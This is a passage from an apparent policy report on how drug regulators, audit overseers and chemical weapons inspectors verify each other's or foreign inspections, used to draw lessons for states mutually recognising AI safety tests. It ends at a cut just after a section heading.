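The package made up for some of the limits on observers. The FDA could compare an inspection auditors had watched with others they had not, and could read the documents the auditors had cited for the indicators the FDA considered essential.

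The FDA then judged the authority against seven criteria. The authority needed legal power to inspect, proper handling of conflicts of interest, an ability to evaluate and reduce risks, adequate oversight of its factories, sufficient resources, qualified inspectors and the means to protect the public from poor-quality drugs. Abdoo (2019), an FDA official, wrote in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* that the FDA wanted conflict-of-interest safeguards that offered a level of protection similar to its own. The FDA had 70 days to decide after it received an English translation of the package. It assigned two teams, so it could assess two countries at a time.

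An inspectorate may be competent before a foreign regulator recognises it, so the FDA calculates an earlier "reference date" and uses reports of inspections completed from that date onwards. To set the date, the FDA considers the authority's latest PIC/S reassessment, its conflict-of-interest rules, and when it completed any corrective actions. Under a similar arrangement for AI, State B might accept the tests that State A's institute ran after correcting a known weakness, even if State B formally recognised the institute a year later.

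The EU had only one authority to assess, the FDA. It audited the agency along the lines of a joint audit, took earlier PIC/S audits into account, and compared US manufacturing rules with its own, finishing in mid-2017. The FDA thus had to accept the kind of scrutiny it applied to the Europeans, whom it assessed country by country.

### The timetable

The 2017 annex set deadlines for the FDA's assessments. Recognition of inspections could begin on 1 November 2017 only if the FDA had assessed at least eight countries, provided that enough of them had sent their packages on time. The whole annex would lapse if the FDA had not assessed all 28 by 15 July 2019, provided the packages had arrived on time. The dates in EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) show that the FDA met every deadline.

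| Deadline | New assessments due | Countries recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden (EMA's list leaves out the eighth, presumably the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU) |
| 1 March 2018 | 4 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania |
| 1 June 2018 | 2 | Ireland, Lithuania |
| 1 December 2018 | 6 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Portugal |
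| 15 July 2019 | 8 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |

The FDA recognised the last EU country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the annex could have lapsed. From that day, EU importers could stop retesting batches of human medicines made and already tested in the United States. The annex allowed this only once the FDA had recognised every EU country, which gave American exporters a reason to want the agency to finish.

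The two sides added veterinary medicines to the agreement on 30 May 2023, when the EU recognised the FDA and the FDA recognised 16 EU countries. The FDA completed the remaining veterinary assessments on 29 May 2026.

Since 1 October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in countries outside the EU and the US, such as India. They decide case by case, according to risk, and may postpone their own inspections. GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026) reports that this followed a pilot programme the authorities announced in 2023. The EU had already relied on FDA inspections within the US for almost eight years when the change took effect.

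### What the agreement leaves out

The annex permanently excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary immunologicals such as animal vaccines. It lists human vaccines and medicines made from plasma as possible additions, which the two sides were supposed to consider by July 2022. In June 2026, EMA still said their inclusion would be decided later. Advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, and medicines for clinical trials also remain outside the annex.

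The mutual recognition agreement only partly covers pre-approval inspections. One side can ask the other to carry one out, but neither routinely accepts inspections the other has done. The FDA explains that these inspections must fit a particular application. Its inspectors check that the data are authentic and that the factory can make the drug as described, and the agency has to decide by a fixed date. In December 2019, officials from both sides agreed to develop a plan for assessing each other's pre-approval work. The trade article *Despite MRA* quotes a 2021 report by the European inspectors' working group saying that the work was on hold. Drug companies still want routine acceptance, according to a survey of 2024 data by EFPIA, the European industry's trade association.

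A routine factory inspection checks whether a company generally works well, while a pre-approval inspection supports a decision about one product. A weapons-risk test before an AI model's release is closer to a pre-approval inspection, since State B has to decide about that particular model. The US and the EU have relied on each other's routine inspections for years but have still not extended the same trust to pre-approval ones.

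Recognition can also be partial. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* page lists the limits it has placed on particular authorities:

| Authority | Limit |
|---|---|
| Malta, human medicines | Excludes sterile and biological products, and highly potent non-sterile drugs |
| Slovakia, human medicines | Covers only chemically made active ingredients for drugs taken by mouth, from factories dedicated to a single product |
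| Bulgaria, veterinary medicines | Excludes sterile products |
| Cyprus, Romania and Slovakia, veterinary medicines | Exclude sterile and biological products, and highly potent non-sterile drugs |

The limits make the FDA's recognition of all EU countries less complete than it sounds, especially for Slovakia. But they also let a regulator accept part of another regulator's work instead of all or none of it. For instance, State B could accept State A's tests of whether models help with cyberattacks but decline its biology tests until State A hired more biologists.

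### The right to inspect anyway

Suppose patients in the United States report a fault in tablets from an Italian factory. The FDA can ask Italy's medicines agency for its inspection report, which the agency must send within 30 days. If the report contains inconsistencies or does not fit the evidence, the FDA can refuse to rely on it, but must give its reasons. The FDA can also request a new inspection focused on specific issues. The Italian agency then has 15 days to say whether it will do so within the requested time. If it declines, the FDA may inspect the factory itself, and Italian inspectors may join.

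The FDA does not have to go through these steps first. Article 18 of the annex lets each side's authorities inspect a factory in the other's territory, provided they notify the other side in writing and let its inspectors join. Such inspections are meant to be an exception to normal practice, but the annex does not define what would justify one or set a minimum notice period. Under the stricter 1998 annex, an importing country could normally send its own inspectors only if the two authorities had failed to resolve a disagreement about a report.

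Each side can also suspend its recognition of an authority by giving written reasons. To keep its recognition, a European authority must be audited every five to six years, and the FDA may observe the audit. If six years pass without an audit, the FDA can itself audit the authority.

Neither side appears to publish how often it still uses its right to send its own inspectors. The best early figures on the agreement's use, from Abdoo, cover roughly the first two years and don't include this count either. The FDA deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European inspection information. EU authorities carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA carried out 14 at theirs.

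Later statistics do not settle the question. *Despite MRA* reports that the FDA's drug inspections rose from 548 in 2022 to 776 in 2023, and that inspections covered by its recognition agreements rose from 144 to 187. The first figures are not limited to Europe, and the second may include countries outside the EU, since the FDA has other agreements. Even a count of FDA visits to EU factories would be hard to interpret, because some would concern vaccines or new drugs that the agreement does not routinely cover.

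For AI testing, a reserved right of this kind would let State B accept most of State A's findings and still check any it doubted. Companies replace their models quickly, so the deadlines would have to be much shorter than the 30 days a European authority has to send a report.

### Why the second attempt succeeded

The biggest practical difference between the failed 1998 annex and the new one was probably the Joint Audit Programme. In 1999 the FDA expected to review and visit each country itself, using criteria it did not yet know how to apply. By 2014 European inspectors were already auditing each other against detailed indicators, and the FDA could watch them before deciding how much to trust the results. The number of countries does not explain the first failure, because the FDA had 15 authorities to assess under the 1998 annex and 28 under the new one, yet it completed the larger task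 on schedule.

The 2012 law was also necessary, or at least very helpful. Before it, the FDA needed each company's consent to share trade secrets, so it could not easily exchange full inspection reports. But the law was not enough on its own, and an agreement took almost five more years. Political interest in trade helped too. The negotiations began as part of talks on a wider US–EU trade deal under President Obama, although the medicines agreement went ahead without that deal.

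The two sides also asked less of each other in 2017. Under the 1998 annex, a regulator would normally have endorsed a foreign report, including its verdict on the factory. Under the 2017 annex, a regulator that accepts a report relies only on its factual findings. If Italian inspectors find a damaged seal on a machine, the FDA accepts that the seal was damaged but decides for itself how serious the problem is and what to do about it. The FDA can also start with routine inspections, leave out the hardest products and recognise one country while still examining another.

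This division between facts and judgement could help in AI testing, where governments may disagree about how much help with a weapon counts as "meaningful". State B could accept that State A's institute ran certain tests and recorded certain scores, and then draw its own conclusion about the risk. To do so, State B would need a report of the questions, settings and results rather than a one-line finding, and State A might consider some of those details too dangerous to share.

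The agreement has reduced duplicate inspections, but there is much less evidence about its effect on medicine safety. Abdoo reported that a committee of the US National Academies, asked by the FDA to study such agreements around the world, found a surprising lack of data on their successes and difficulties. He agreed that the US–EU agreement needed better measures than the number of inspections avoided. A regulator that stops visiting a foreign factory also loses its most direct way of checking whether the foreign inspectors missed something.

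## How does the FDA inspect drug plants abroad, and what does advance notice change?

The FDA has recognition agreements only with European regulators, so it sends its own investigators to most other countries that make drugs for American patients. India and China matter most, as together they had nearly 40 per cent of the foreign plants supplying the US market in January 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Drug Safety* (2024). The FDA has usually given foreign plants notice of inspections, up to 12 weeks ahead, while most American plants got none. Since 2014 it has tried, on and off, to make more surprise visits, first in India and later in China. Its experience is relevant to how much warning State A's evaluator should get before State B's auditors arrive.

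### The power to inspect

A federal statute, 21 U.S.C. 374, authorizes FDA investigators to enter and inspect drug factories in the United States. The statute does not apply abroad, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *U.S. FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025), so the agency usually coordinates with the local health authority first. In India, for example, an investigator needs a visa from the Indian government and cannot force entry to a plant.

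The FDA does control access to the American market. The 2012 law that let it recognise foreign inspections also added a penalty for refusal, 21 U.S.C. 351(j). If a plant's owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let investigators in, the law treats the plant's drugs as adulterated. The FDA can then keep them out of the country without proving that anything is wrong with them. When the FDA announced in May 2025 that it would make more surprise visits abroad, it reminded companies that it could act against any firm that refused entry.

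A host state can still hinder inspections. Indian officials once accused FDA investigators of inspecting plants without Indian inspectors present, according to FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge*. They said this broke an agreement that local regulators could attend as observers. The FDA denied the accusation and said it was still working out how to include them. Requiring local observers also makes surprise inspections harder, because someone in the host government has to know about the visit beforehand.

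FDA officials told GAO that a new visa process, pandemic travel rules and new laws on espionage and national security slowed the agency's programme of unannounced visits in China. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) lists unreliable transport in remote areas and the need for escorts in restricted economic zones among the reasons the agency had avoided such visits abroad.

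### From the list of plants to an import alert

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) describes how the FDA chooses plants for routine inspection from a catalogue of more than 4,000 at home and abroad. Any plant the FDA has never inspected, or has not inspected for five years, goes on the year's list automatically. A model ranks the others by risk, based on the type of plant, its record, the risk of its products and the time since its last inspection. For fiscal year 2020, the FDA had the staff for 1,500 routine inspections. It assigned 450 to the automatic group and 1,050 to the highest-risk plants among the rest, which left about 2,700 plants for later years.

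FDA officials believe the catalogue omits many foreign plants that never registered because their products reach the United States indirectly, for example through a German factory that buys a Chinese ingredient. The catalogue also includes plants that registered but ship nothing to the United States. In fiscal years 2017 and 2018, about 40 per cent of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office were for plants that turned out not to need one. Local staff then began telephoning newly registered plants, and the share fell below 10 per cent in 2019.

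The FDA also makes pre-approval and for-cause inspections. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) reported in 2015 that a visit usually lasts three to seven days. On a routine visit, investigators examine how the plant handles materials, production, equipment, packaging, laboratory work and quality control. At the end, they may give the managers a Form 483, which lists conditions that may violate US law. The company can reply with a plan to correct them.

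FDA reviewers then put the inspection into one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the investigators found nothing significant, and "voluntary action indicated" leaves the corrections to the company. "Official action indicated" means the problems are serious enough for the agency to act. It may send a warning letter, threatening enforcement if the company does not fix the violations promptly. It may also put the plant on an import alert, a notice to FDA staff that they have enough evidence to detain its products at the border.

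Reviewers do not always accept the investigator's recommendation. Between fiscal years 2018 and 2020, investigators or their supervisors recommended official action after 336 routine and for-cause inspections abroad, and reviewers downgraded 137 of those recommendations. A reviewer may downgrade a recommendation because the evidence is too weak, or because the company has made or promised adequate corrections. The number of official-action cases therefore depends on reviewers' judgement as well as conditions in the plants.

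### Notice, translators and vacancies

The amount of notice has depended largely on where the investigator lives. In fiscal year 2018, US-based investigators generally gave foreign plants 12 weeks' notice, while those living in China or India gave five days or less, according to GAO. Investigators travelling from the United States may need several months to get visas and arrange the trip. Resident investigators took part in only 27 per cent of that year's inspections in China and 10 per cent of those in India.

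The FDA has struggled to keep investigators in India and China. In June 2024, four of its seven positions in India and seven of its nine in China were vacant. Officials said that staff worried about future lockdowns in China and about arbitrary enforcement of its security laws. At home, the agency hired 105 investigators into its general pool between October 2021 and June 2024 and lost the same number.

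US-based investigators typically travel for three weeks and inspect several plants in a row. Eight of the 12 full-time specialists in foreign inspections told GAO that they had little flexibility to stay longer. If a plant produces its records slowly, investigators may therefore have to leave before reviewing them all.

The FDA has also typically relied on a translator supplied by the plant, and it cannot judge the translator's competence or check that the translation is complete. It designed a trial in China with interpreters from the US State Department, but told GAO in July 2025 that the trial could not start without more resources. Even without a language barrier, State B's auditors could have a similar problem if they depended on State A's engineers to search the test logs for them.

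Investigators told GAO that advance notice makes it harder to see how a plant works day to day. Some of a company's preparation may be harmless or even useful, such as replacing a worn seal. The greater danger is that the company will use the time to fix its paperwork.

### Two cases of falsified records

GAO describes a Chinese plant where an FDA investigator asked staff whether certain documents were valid and learned that multiple documents had been fabricated for the inspection. They included production records for several drugs, annual product reviews and reports meant to show that the plant's cleaning methods worked. The plant could not supply basic manufacturing records that US rules require. Forging such a set would take some time, and 12 weeks would be ample. The investigator exposed the fraud by questioning staff, which can work whether or not they expect the visit.

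Fierce Pharma's *FDA slams Intas, Ipca over manufacturing shortfalls at 3 Indian plants* describes a different kind of falsification at Intas, an Indian drug company. Workers there inspected finished injectable drugs by eye for particles and recorded how many units they rejected. The FDA said workers appeared to manipulate the data routinely "to stay just below the established reject particle limits". It also found a pattern of records in which someone had changed counts that exceeded the limits. Intas had also not properly restricted its computer systems to authorised staff.

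The Intas falsification left a trace in ordinary production records, so an inspector might not need a surprise visit to find it. If the counts for many batches fall just under the limit and almost none fall just over it, the inspector has a reason to ask for the original sheets. AI auditors could look for the same pattern. If an institute's scores repeatedly landed just below its threshold for "meaningful" help with a weapon, State B could ask to see the original grades and any later changes. Advance notice would matter more if the institute could replace the original grades before the auditors arrived.

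### What the surprise-visit pilots have measured

The FDA first tried short notice in India between January 2014 and August 2015, giving plants one business day's warning or less. Gujarat Samachar's *US Congress expresses concern over effectiveness of FDA inspections in India* (2023) reports that the visits exposed widespread misconduct, including falsified quality records. But the FDA had chosen sites that it already believed had significant problems, according to a congressional letter quoted by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, so investigators would expect to find more trouble there with or without notice. The FDA decided not to extend the initiative, partly because it lacked an adequate protocol and criteria for evaluating the results.

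Congress later set aside $3.5 million for new pilots, and the FDA began one in India in March 2022. This time it planned to compare unannounced inspections with announced ones. Plants in the unannounced group get 72 hours' notice or less, sometimes less than an hour, while those in the announced group get at least eight weeks. The FDA aims for about 250 inspections of each kind across India and China. It is collecting data on their cost and length, what the investigators observed, and what they thought of the visits.

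By May 2024 the FDA had started 94 unannounced and 20 announced inspections in India, and 16 unannounced and 12 announced inspections in China. These numbers were too small to show much about the effect of advance notice. In GAO's data for 2018 to 2020, about 11 per cent of all foreign drug inspections ended in official action. At that rate, the 20 announced inspections in India would produce about two such cases, and one more would raise the total by half. With 250 inspections in each group, the FDA would expect around 27 cases per group, and a doubling in either group would be easy to detect.

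The number of investigators could also skew the pilot's results. For safety, the FDA sends two on each unannounced visit, although most past inspections had only one. If announced visits have only one, investigators could find more problems on the unannounced visits simply because two people were looking. The FDA also needs to choose plants for the two groups in the same way, or it will repeat the mistake of 2014.

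According to an internal evaluation of the first phase in India, finished in April 2023, FDA investigators on two surprise visits found another country's inspectors already at the plant, which caused no difficulty. Two other visits failed. One company had gone out of business, and staff at the other plant, which was already on import alert, said it was not ready for inspection. Each time, the investigators went to a different plant the next day. State B's auditors would have fewer other sites to visit. If they arrived unannounced at State A's institute, they might find no test under way, or find that the only person allowed to open the logs was away.

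The FDA does not appear to have published a comparison of what the two groups of inspections found. Pharma Manufacturing reported that the agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025. The FDA reportedly paused the pilot after layoffs that April removed many of the workers who arranged travel (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). Sidley says that the pilot led to a significant increase in warning letters, import alerts and delayed drug approvals, but gives no figures. That increase cannot be attributed to surprise without the number of enforcement actions per visit and a comparable group of announced visits.

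### Other comparisons and what confounds them

In its May 2025 announcement, the FDA said it had found serious deficiencies "more than twice as often" in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign firms had advance warning. That comparison covered all its inspections, including those of food and medical devices. But in GAO's figures for drug plants, 244 of 2,286 foreign inspections (10.7 per cent) ended in official action between fiscal years 2018 and 2020, against 203 of 1,812 domestic ones (11.2 per cent). The rate was higher in China and India than in the United States, so plants in other countries must have brought the foreign average down.

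Neither set of figures can isolate the effect of advance notice. The FDA chooses many of the plants it inspects by risk, and those it visits abroad may differ from those at home in their products and past records. Foreign plants may do worse because they are worse, or do about as well because the notice gave them time to hide problems.

The effect of advance notice is hard to isolate even when comparing announced and unannounced inspections within one country, because the decision to announce an inspection often depends on the plant's history (FDA, 2019). For-cause inspections are also more likely to find deficiencies, so a year with many of them will show worse results whatever the notice policy.

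The trend in the official-action rate for India can be misleading. The rate fell from 44 per cent in 2021 to 7 per cent in 2024, according to Agarwal and Kumar, analysts at an Indian ratings agency, who credit better preparation and compliance. But GAO counts only nine FDA inspections in India in fiscal year 2021, so four bad results would be enough to give 44 per cent. The pandemic had also stopped most routine visits, and the FDA was making more for-cause inspections than routine ones. The later fall coincided with the pilot, but that alone does not show that surprise visits find fewer problems.

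The time since the last inspection can also distort a comparison of announced and surprise inspections. A study led by Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, found that compliance tended to be lower when more time had passed since the previous visit, RAPS reported. If the FDA made surprise visits mainly to plants it had not inspected for years, it would probably find more violations for that reason.

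The FDA has since moved further towards unannounced inspections. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, written in 2026 by senior FDA officials Miller and Zeta, gives the share of unannounced inspections for the agency's India and China offices. The approximate numbers of visits in the table are calculated from Miller and Zeta's percentages and totals.

| Office | Fiscal year 2025 | Part of fiscal year 2026 |
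|---|---|---|
| India | 47% of 139 inspections (about 65) | 87% of 76 inspections (about 66) |
| China | 19% of 192 inspections (about 36) | 61% of 114 inspections (about 70) |

In India, the share of visits that were unannounced rose mostly because the office made far fewer announced ones. With the year not yet over, its unannounced visits had only matched the previous year's total. In China, the number of unannounced visits roughly doubled. Miller and Zeta call unannounced inspections a more effective way to assess manufacturing quality, but they report only how many took place, not what inspectors found. The figures may also leave out trips by investigators based in the United States.

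The drug pilots have not yet produced a measured effect, so the case for short notice in AI testing depends mainly on reasoning about what people can do with 12 weeks' warning. That reasoning is fairly strong when the evidence is easy to alter, as ordinary computer files are, but weaker when a secure system has already recorded every run.

### What could replace market access?

A drug company that turns away the FDA risks losing its American sales. A government institute that turned away State B's auditors would lose no sales, because it has none, and State B could not put the British or American institute on an import alert. How much pressure State B could apply would depend on who ran the test:

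- If the developer's own team ran it, State B could copy the American rule and treat the model as untested whenever the developer delayed, limited or refused an audit. The developer would then risk losing customers in State B.
- If a private evaluator ran it, State B could stop accepting that evaluator's reports. Developers who wanted to sell in State B would have a reason to hire someone else.
- If State A's institute ran it, State B could reject the institute's finding and restrict the model, but the cost would fall on the developer, which may have had no say in the refusal.

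In the last case, the developer might press its government to admit the auditors, but it might fail, especially if the government objected over classified work. State B could make the penalty fairer by letting the developer get a second test from an evaluator that accepts audits. That would take extra time, and the second evaluator might lack the institute's access to secret knowledge about weapons.

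All of these penalties work only if State B legally requires testing, which few states do, and can keep out a model that does not meet the requirement. The FDA can stop a shipment of tablets at a port, but State B would find it much harder to stop downloads of a model whose files are freely available online. The size of State B's market also matters. Drug companies have a strong reason to satisfy the FDA because the American market is so valuable, but an AI developer might leave a small country out of its launch.

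Blocking drug imports can hurt even the United States. The law firm Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) warns that import alerts could cause short-term drug shortages. India and China supply about 32 per cent of generic drugs and 45 per cent of active ingredients, according to a congressional letter quoted by Madhyamam, so the FDA cannot cut off many plants at once without hurting patients. State A would know that a state whose companies and hospitals relied on its models faced a similar choice.

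Governments could offer each other access instead of threatening a penalty. State B might open its own institute to State A's auditors, much as the FDA submitted to a European audit in the US–EU agreement. This would appeal to State A only if it wanted to rely on State B's tests, so a country with a small institute would have little to offer. Several such countries could send a joint audit team and agree to accept the findings of State A's institute only if it let the team in. If the institute refused, it would lose influence in all of those countries, though a government that did not care about foreign recognition could still say no.

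A rule modelled on 21 U.S.C. 351(j) would also need a narrower definition of refusal. The American law penalises a plant that "limits" an inspection, but an institute that tests for weapons risks would have to limit what foreign auditors saw, at least to avoid revealing how to build a weapon. State B would need a way to tell whether a limit protects dangerous information or hides a poor test.

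## What have states allowed when the site or the records were secret?

A host that admits foreign inspectors to a secret site wants them to answer one question and learn nothing else. In 2022 China let American inspectors read complete audit records that it had withheld for more than a decade. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can enter military sites, but the host may cover or remove sensitive items. Governments have opened some biological laboratories to foreign visitors, mostly without binding rules. The agencies that certify secure IT products assess one another's work.

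### The dispute over Chinese audit records

A company that sells shares in the United States must have an outside accounting firm check its financial statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects those firms. In more than 50 jurisdictions, its inspectors read a firm's working papers, which record what the firm checked and how it reached its opinion, and interview the staff who did the work. Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors" for AI on the PCAOB. In AI testing, the accounting firm would be the evaluator and the working papers would be the test logs.

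For years China resisted American access to audit documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In 2009 its securities regulator limited that access on national-security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection programme in 2016, but the PCAOB judged the access insufficient and the pilot reached an impasse.

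Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before the Americans saw them. The PCAOB replied that other countries had similar laws. It had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities without giving up what American law required, according to a 2021 report quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues report on China Hong Kong determinations*. Mainland China and Hong Kong became the only two jurisdictions that refused the inspections, citing national security and confidentiality, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*.

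Audit papers can contain real secrets, such as a state-owned telecommunications company's contracts with the armed forces. But a government can also invoke secrecy to protect a badly run company, and the PCAOB could not tell the two cases apart without seeing the papers.

Congress broke the deadlock with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. Under the Act, a company would lose the right to trade on American markets if a foreign government blocked the PCAOB from inspecting its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was obstructing its inspections of 15 accounting firms, which had signed audit reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion. The first trading bans could have followed in 2024.

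The penalty would have fallen on companies that did not control their government's policy, but the government changed it anyway. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law probably prompted China to reach an agreement. This is the best evidence that market access can lead a state that treats records as secret to change its policy.

### What the two governments promised

The PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. Neither side has published the text, reportedly at China's request. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), issued the same day, lists three commitments. The board would choose which firms and audits to inspect and which suspected violations to investigate, without consulting Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete working papers and keep information as needed. They would also have direct access to everyone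 involved in the audits.

The Chinese regulator described the same agreement differently. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's comparison, the American law firm Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, and China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement*.

| Issue | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
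| Choosing what to inspect | The PCAOB decides alone | The two sides communicate thoroughly when they plan inspections |
| Obtaining papers | Inspectors see everything, with nothing removed | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and transfer them |
| Interviews | Investigators question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors use a "view only" procedure for restricted data | Chinese data laws apply, and both regulators agree on how to use and protect the data |
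| Direction | American inspectors examine Chinese firms | Each side may inspect the relevant firms in the other's jurisdiction |

Some of these differences could matter a great deal. An accountant may be less frank with an American investigator while a Chinese official is in the room, and an official who transfers the papers can delay them. China had already given up a more restrictive position before the agreement. According to Davis Polk, China's April 2022 draft rules dropped a requirement that Chinese authorities take the main role in on-site inspections and that foreign regulators rely on the results.

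"View only" was the main protection for restricted data, such as information that identifies individuals. An inspector could read the data in full but would not automatically take a copy. With redaction, by contrast, the host blacks out passages and the inspector has to trust that they were irrelevant. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, said the agreement allowed no redaction or withholding for any reason.

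### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December describes how the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong between September and November 2022 to find out whether China would keep its promises. Inspectors chose two accounting firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. Neither firm learned it had been chosen until after the two governments signed the agreement, so each had at most a few weeks to prepare.

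The inspectors began with five audits, three at one firm and two at the other. They then added one audit at each firm where that firm had done part of the work for another accounting firm. They added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. AI auditors would also need the freedom to add to their selection, since they might learn only after arriving that the institute had run a second set of tests.

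To test whether China would allow access in the hardest cases, the PCAOB chose audits of the kinds that Chinese authorities had previously closed to it, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. The inspectors read thousands of pages, and the PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities redacted nothing and arranged every interview it asked for. The PCAOB also requested two large document transfers, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, and received both on time. Separately, its investigators took testimony from witnesses they had named to the Chinese regulator in August.

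On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction. The SEC chair welcomed the result but said it applied only to 2022, in a statement that the legal publisher CCH reproduced.

The PCAOB's final inspection reports, published in May 2023, also identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, meaning that the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board could publish these results without exposing state secrets because it could describe the accountants' work and did not need to reproduce the papers. State B's auditors could likewise report, without printing any of the questions, that a biology test had no human check on its grading.

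### What complete access may have missed

The PCAOB's account is detailed, but it does not name the eight companies and comes from a body that had just announced a success. In September 2022 the Congressional Research Service noted that the first batch of selections included no state-owned firms managed by the central government. This does not contradict the PCAOB, since other state-owned companies belong to local governments and the board added audits later. But it is unclear whether inspectors saw the records China most wanted to protect.

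Inspectors may no longer be able to see some of those records, because in August 2022 five of China's largest state-owned companies announced that they would leave American exchanges. The law firm WilmerHale suggested in *Three Reasons the PCAOB’s Agreement With China May Not Have Changed the Landscape* (2022) that such departures might make China more permissive about inspections. With fewer sensitive companies listed in the United States, China would have less to lose by letting inspectors see the records of the rest.

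Sensitive information might also never enter the working papers. Davis Polk pointed out that Chinese rules make the listed company primarily responsible for protecting information, so the company would help decide whether material it gives its auditors contains state secrets. If it withheld a secret contract from the accountants, American inspectors could read the accountants' entire file and find no sign of it. An AI institute could likewise run its most sensitive tests on a separate classified system and show foreigners only the logs of the ordinary ones. Auditors would need to ask which tests the institute ran, as well as whether they had seen all the records of a given test.

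The agreement has lasted, under some strain. Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two in December 2022, and the PCAOB reconsiders its position at least once a year. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no finding of obstruction in effect in late 2025. In February 2026, however, SEC chair Paul Atkins said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The board has not announced a finding of obstruction since then.

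In October 2026, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes it as the first visit by a head of the board, amid closer scrutiny in Washington. He watched PCAOB inspectors work in Shanghai and met the head of China's securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, according to *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin. In 2022, the board had tested the agreement entirely from Hong Kong, which the Congressional Research Service saw as a way for China to keep the Americans at a distance.

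### Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspects sites that members have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, calls this right a key element of the treaty's verification system.

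The OPCW, rather than the requesting state, carries out a challenge inspection. Only inspectors specially designated for challenge inspections can serve on its team, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The requesting state may propose an observer from its own country or a third state. The host can refuse the observer, but the inspectors then record the refusal in their report.

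The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the host no veto over whether an undeclared site is inspected. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the host nor the requesting state takes part in that decision. Unless the Council stops it, the inspection follows a fixed timetable.

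| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival at the border or airport | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary the requesting state has drawn around the site, or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host brings the team to the site |
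| 108 hours | The host gives the team access inside the requested boundary |
| Up to 84 hours from the start of the inspection | The team works on site, unless the host agrees to a longer stay |

A host might therefore have five days between learning of the inspection and letting inspectors in. To limit what the host can do in that time, the treaty has inspectors watch the exits. They may check departing vehicles other than private cars, but not people on foot. This works for a suspected store of nerve agent, because tonnes of chemicals are hard to remove unnoticed. It would do little at an AI institute, where someone could delete the records of a run without leaving the building.

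### Managed access, step by step

Once inside the boundary, the team and the host negotiate how much the inspectors will see. These rules are called managed access. They let the host protect sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. In this treaty, the host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and turn off instruments that show data
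- limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals, or the products of their breakdown, are present
- let inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings at random, instead of entering them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

Suppose the OPCW suspects that a hangar on an air base contains nerve agent, while the host wants to hide a new aircraft there. The host can cover the aircraft before the inspectors enter. If an inspector asks whether there is a chemical tank under the cover, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that there isn't. The host might lift one corner, or let the inspector look in from the doorway. It might also allow a wipe sample from the floor, on condition that the instrument reports only whether nerve agent is present and nothing about the aircraft's fuel or coatings.

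A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means, and this duty is as important as its right to cover things. The inspectors also assess the host's cooperation in their final report, so a host that covers everything without explaining anything risks a finding of obstruction. The American rule against "limiting" a drug inspection has no comparable compromise. State B could borrow the compromise by allowing State A's institute to withhold an item only if the institute offered another way to answer the auditors' question.

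### The American exceptions

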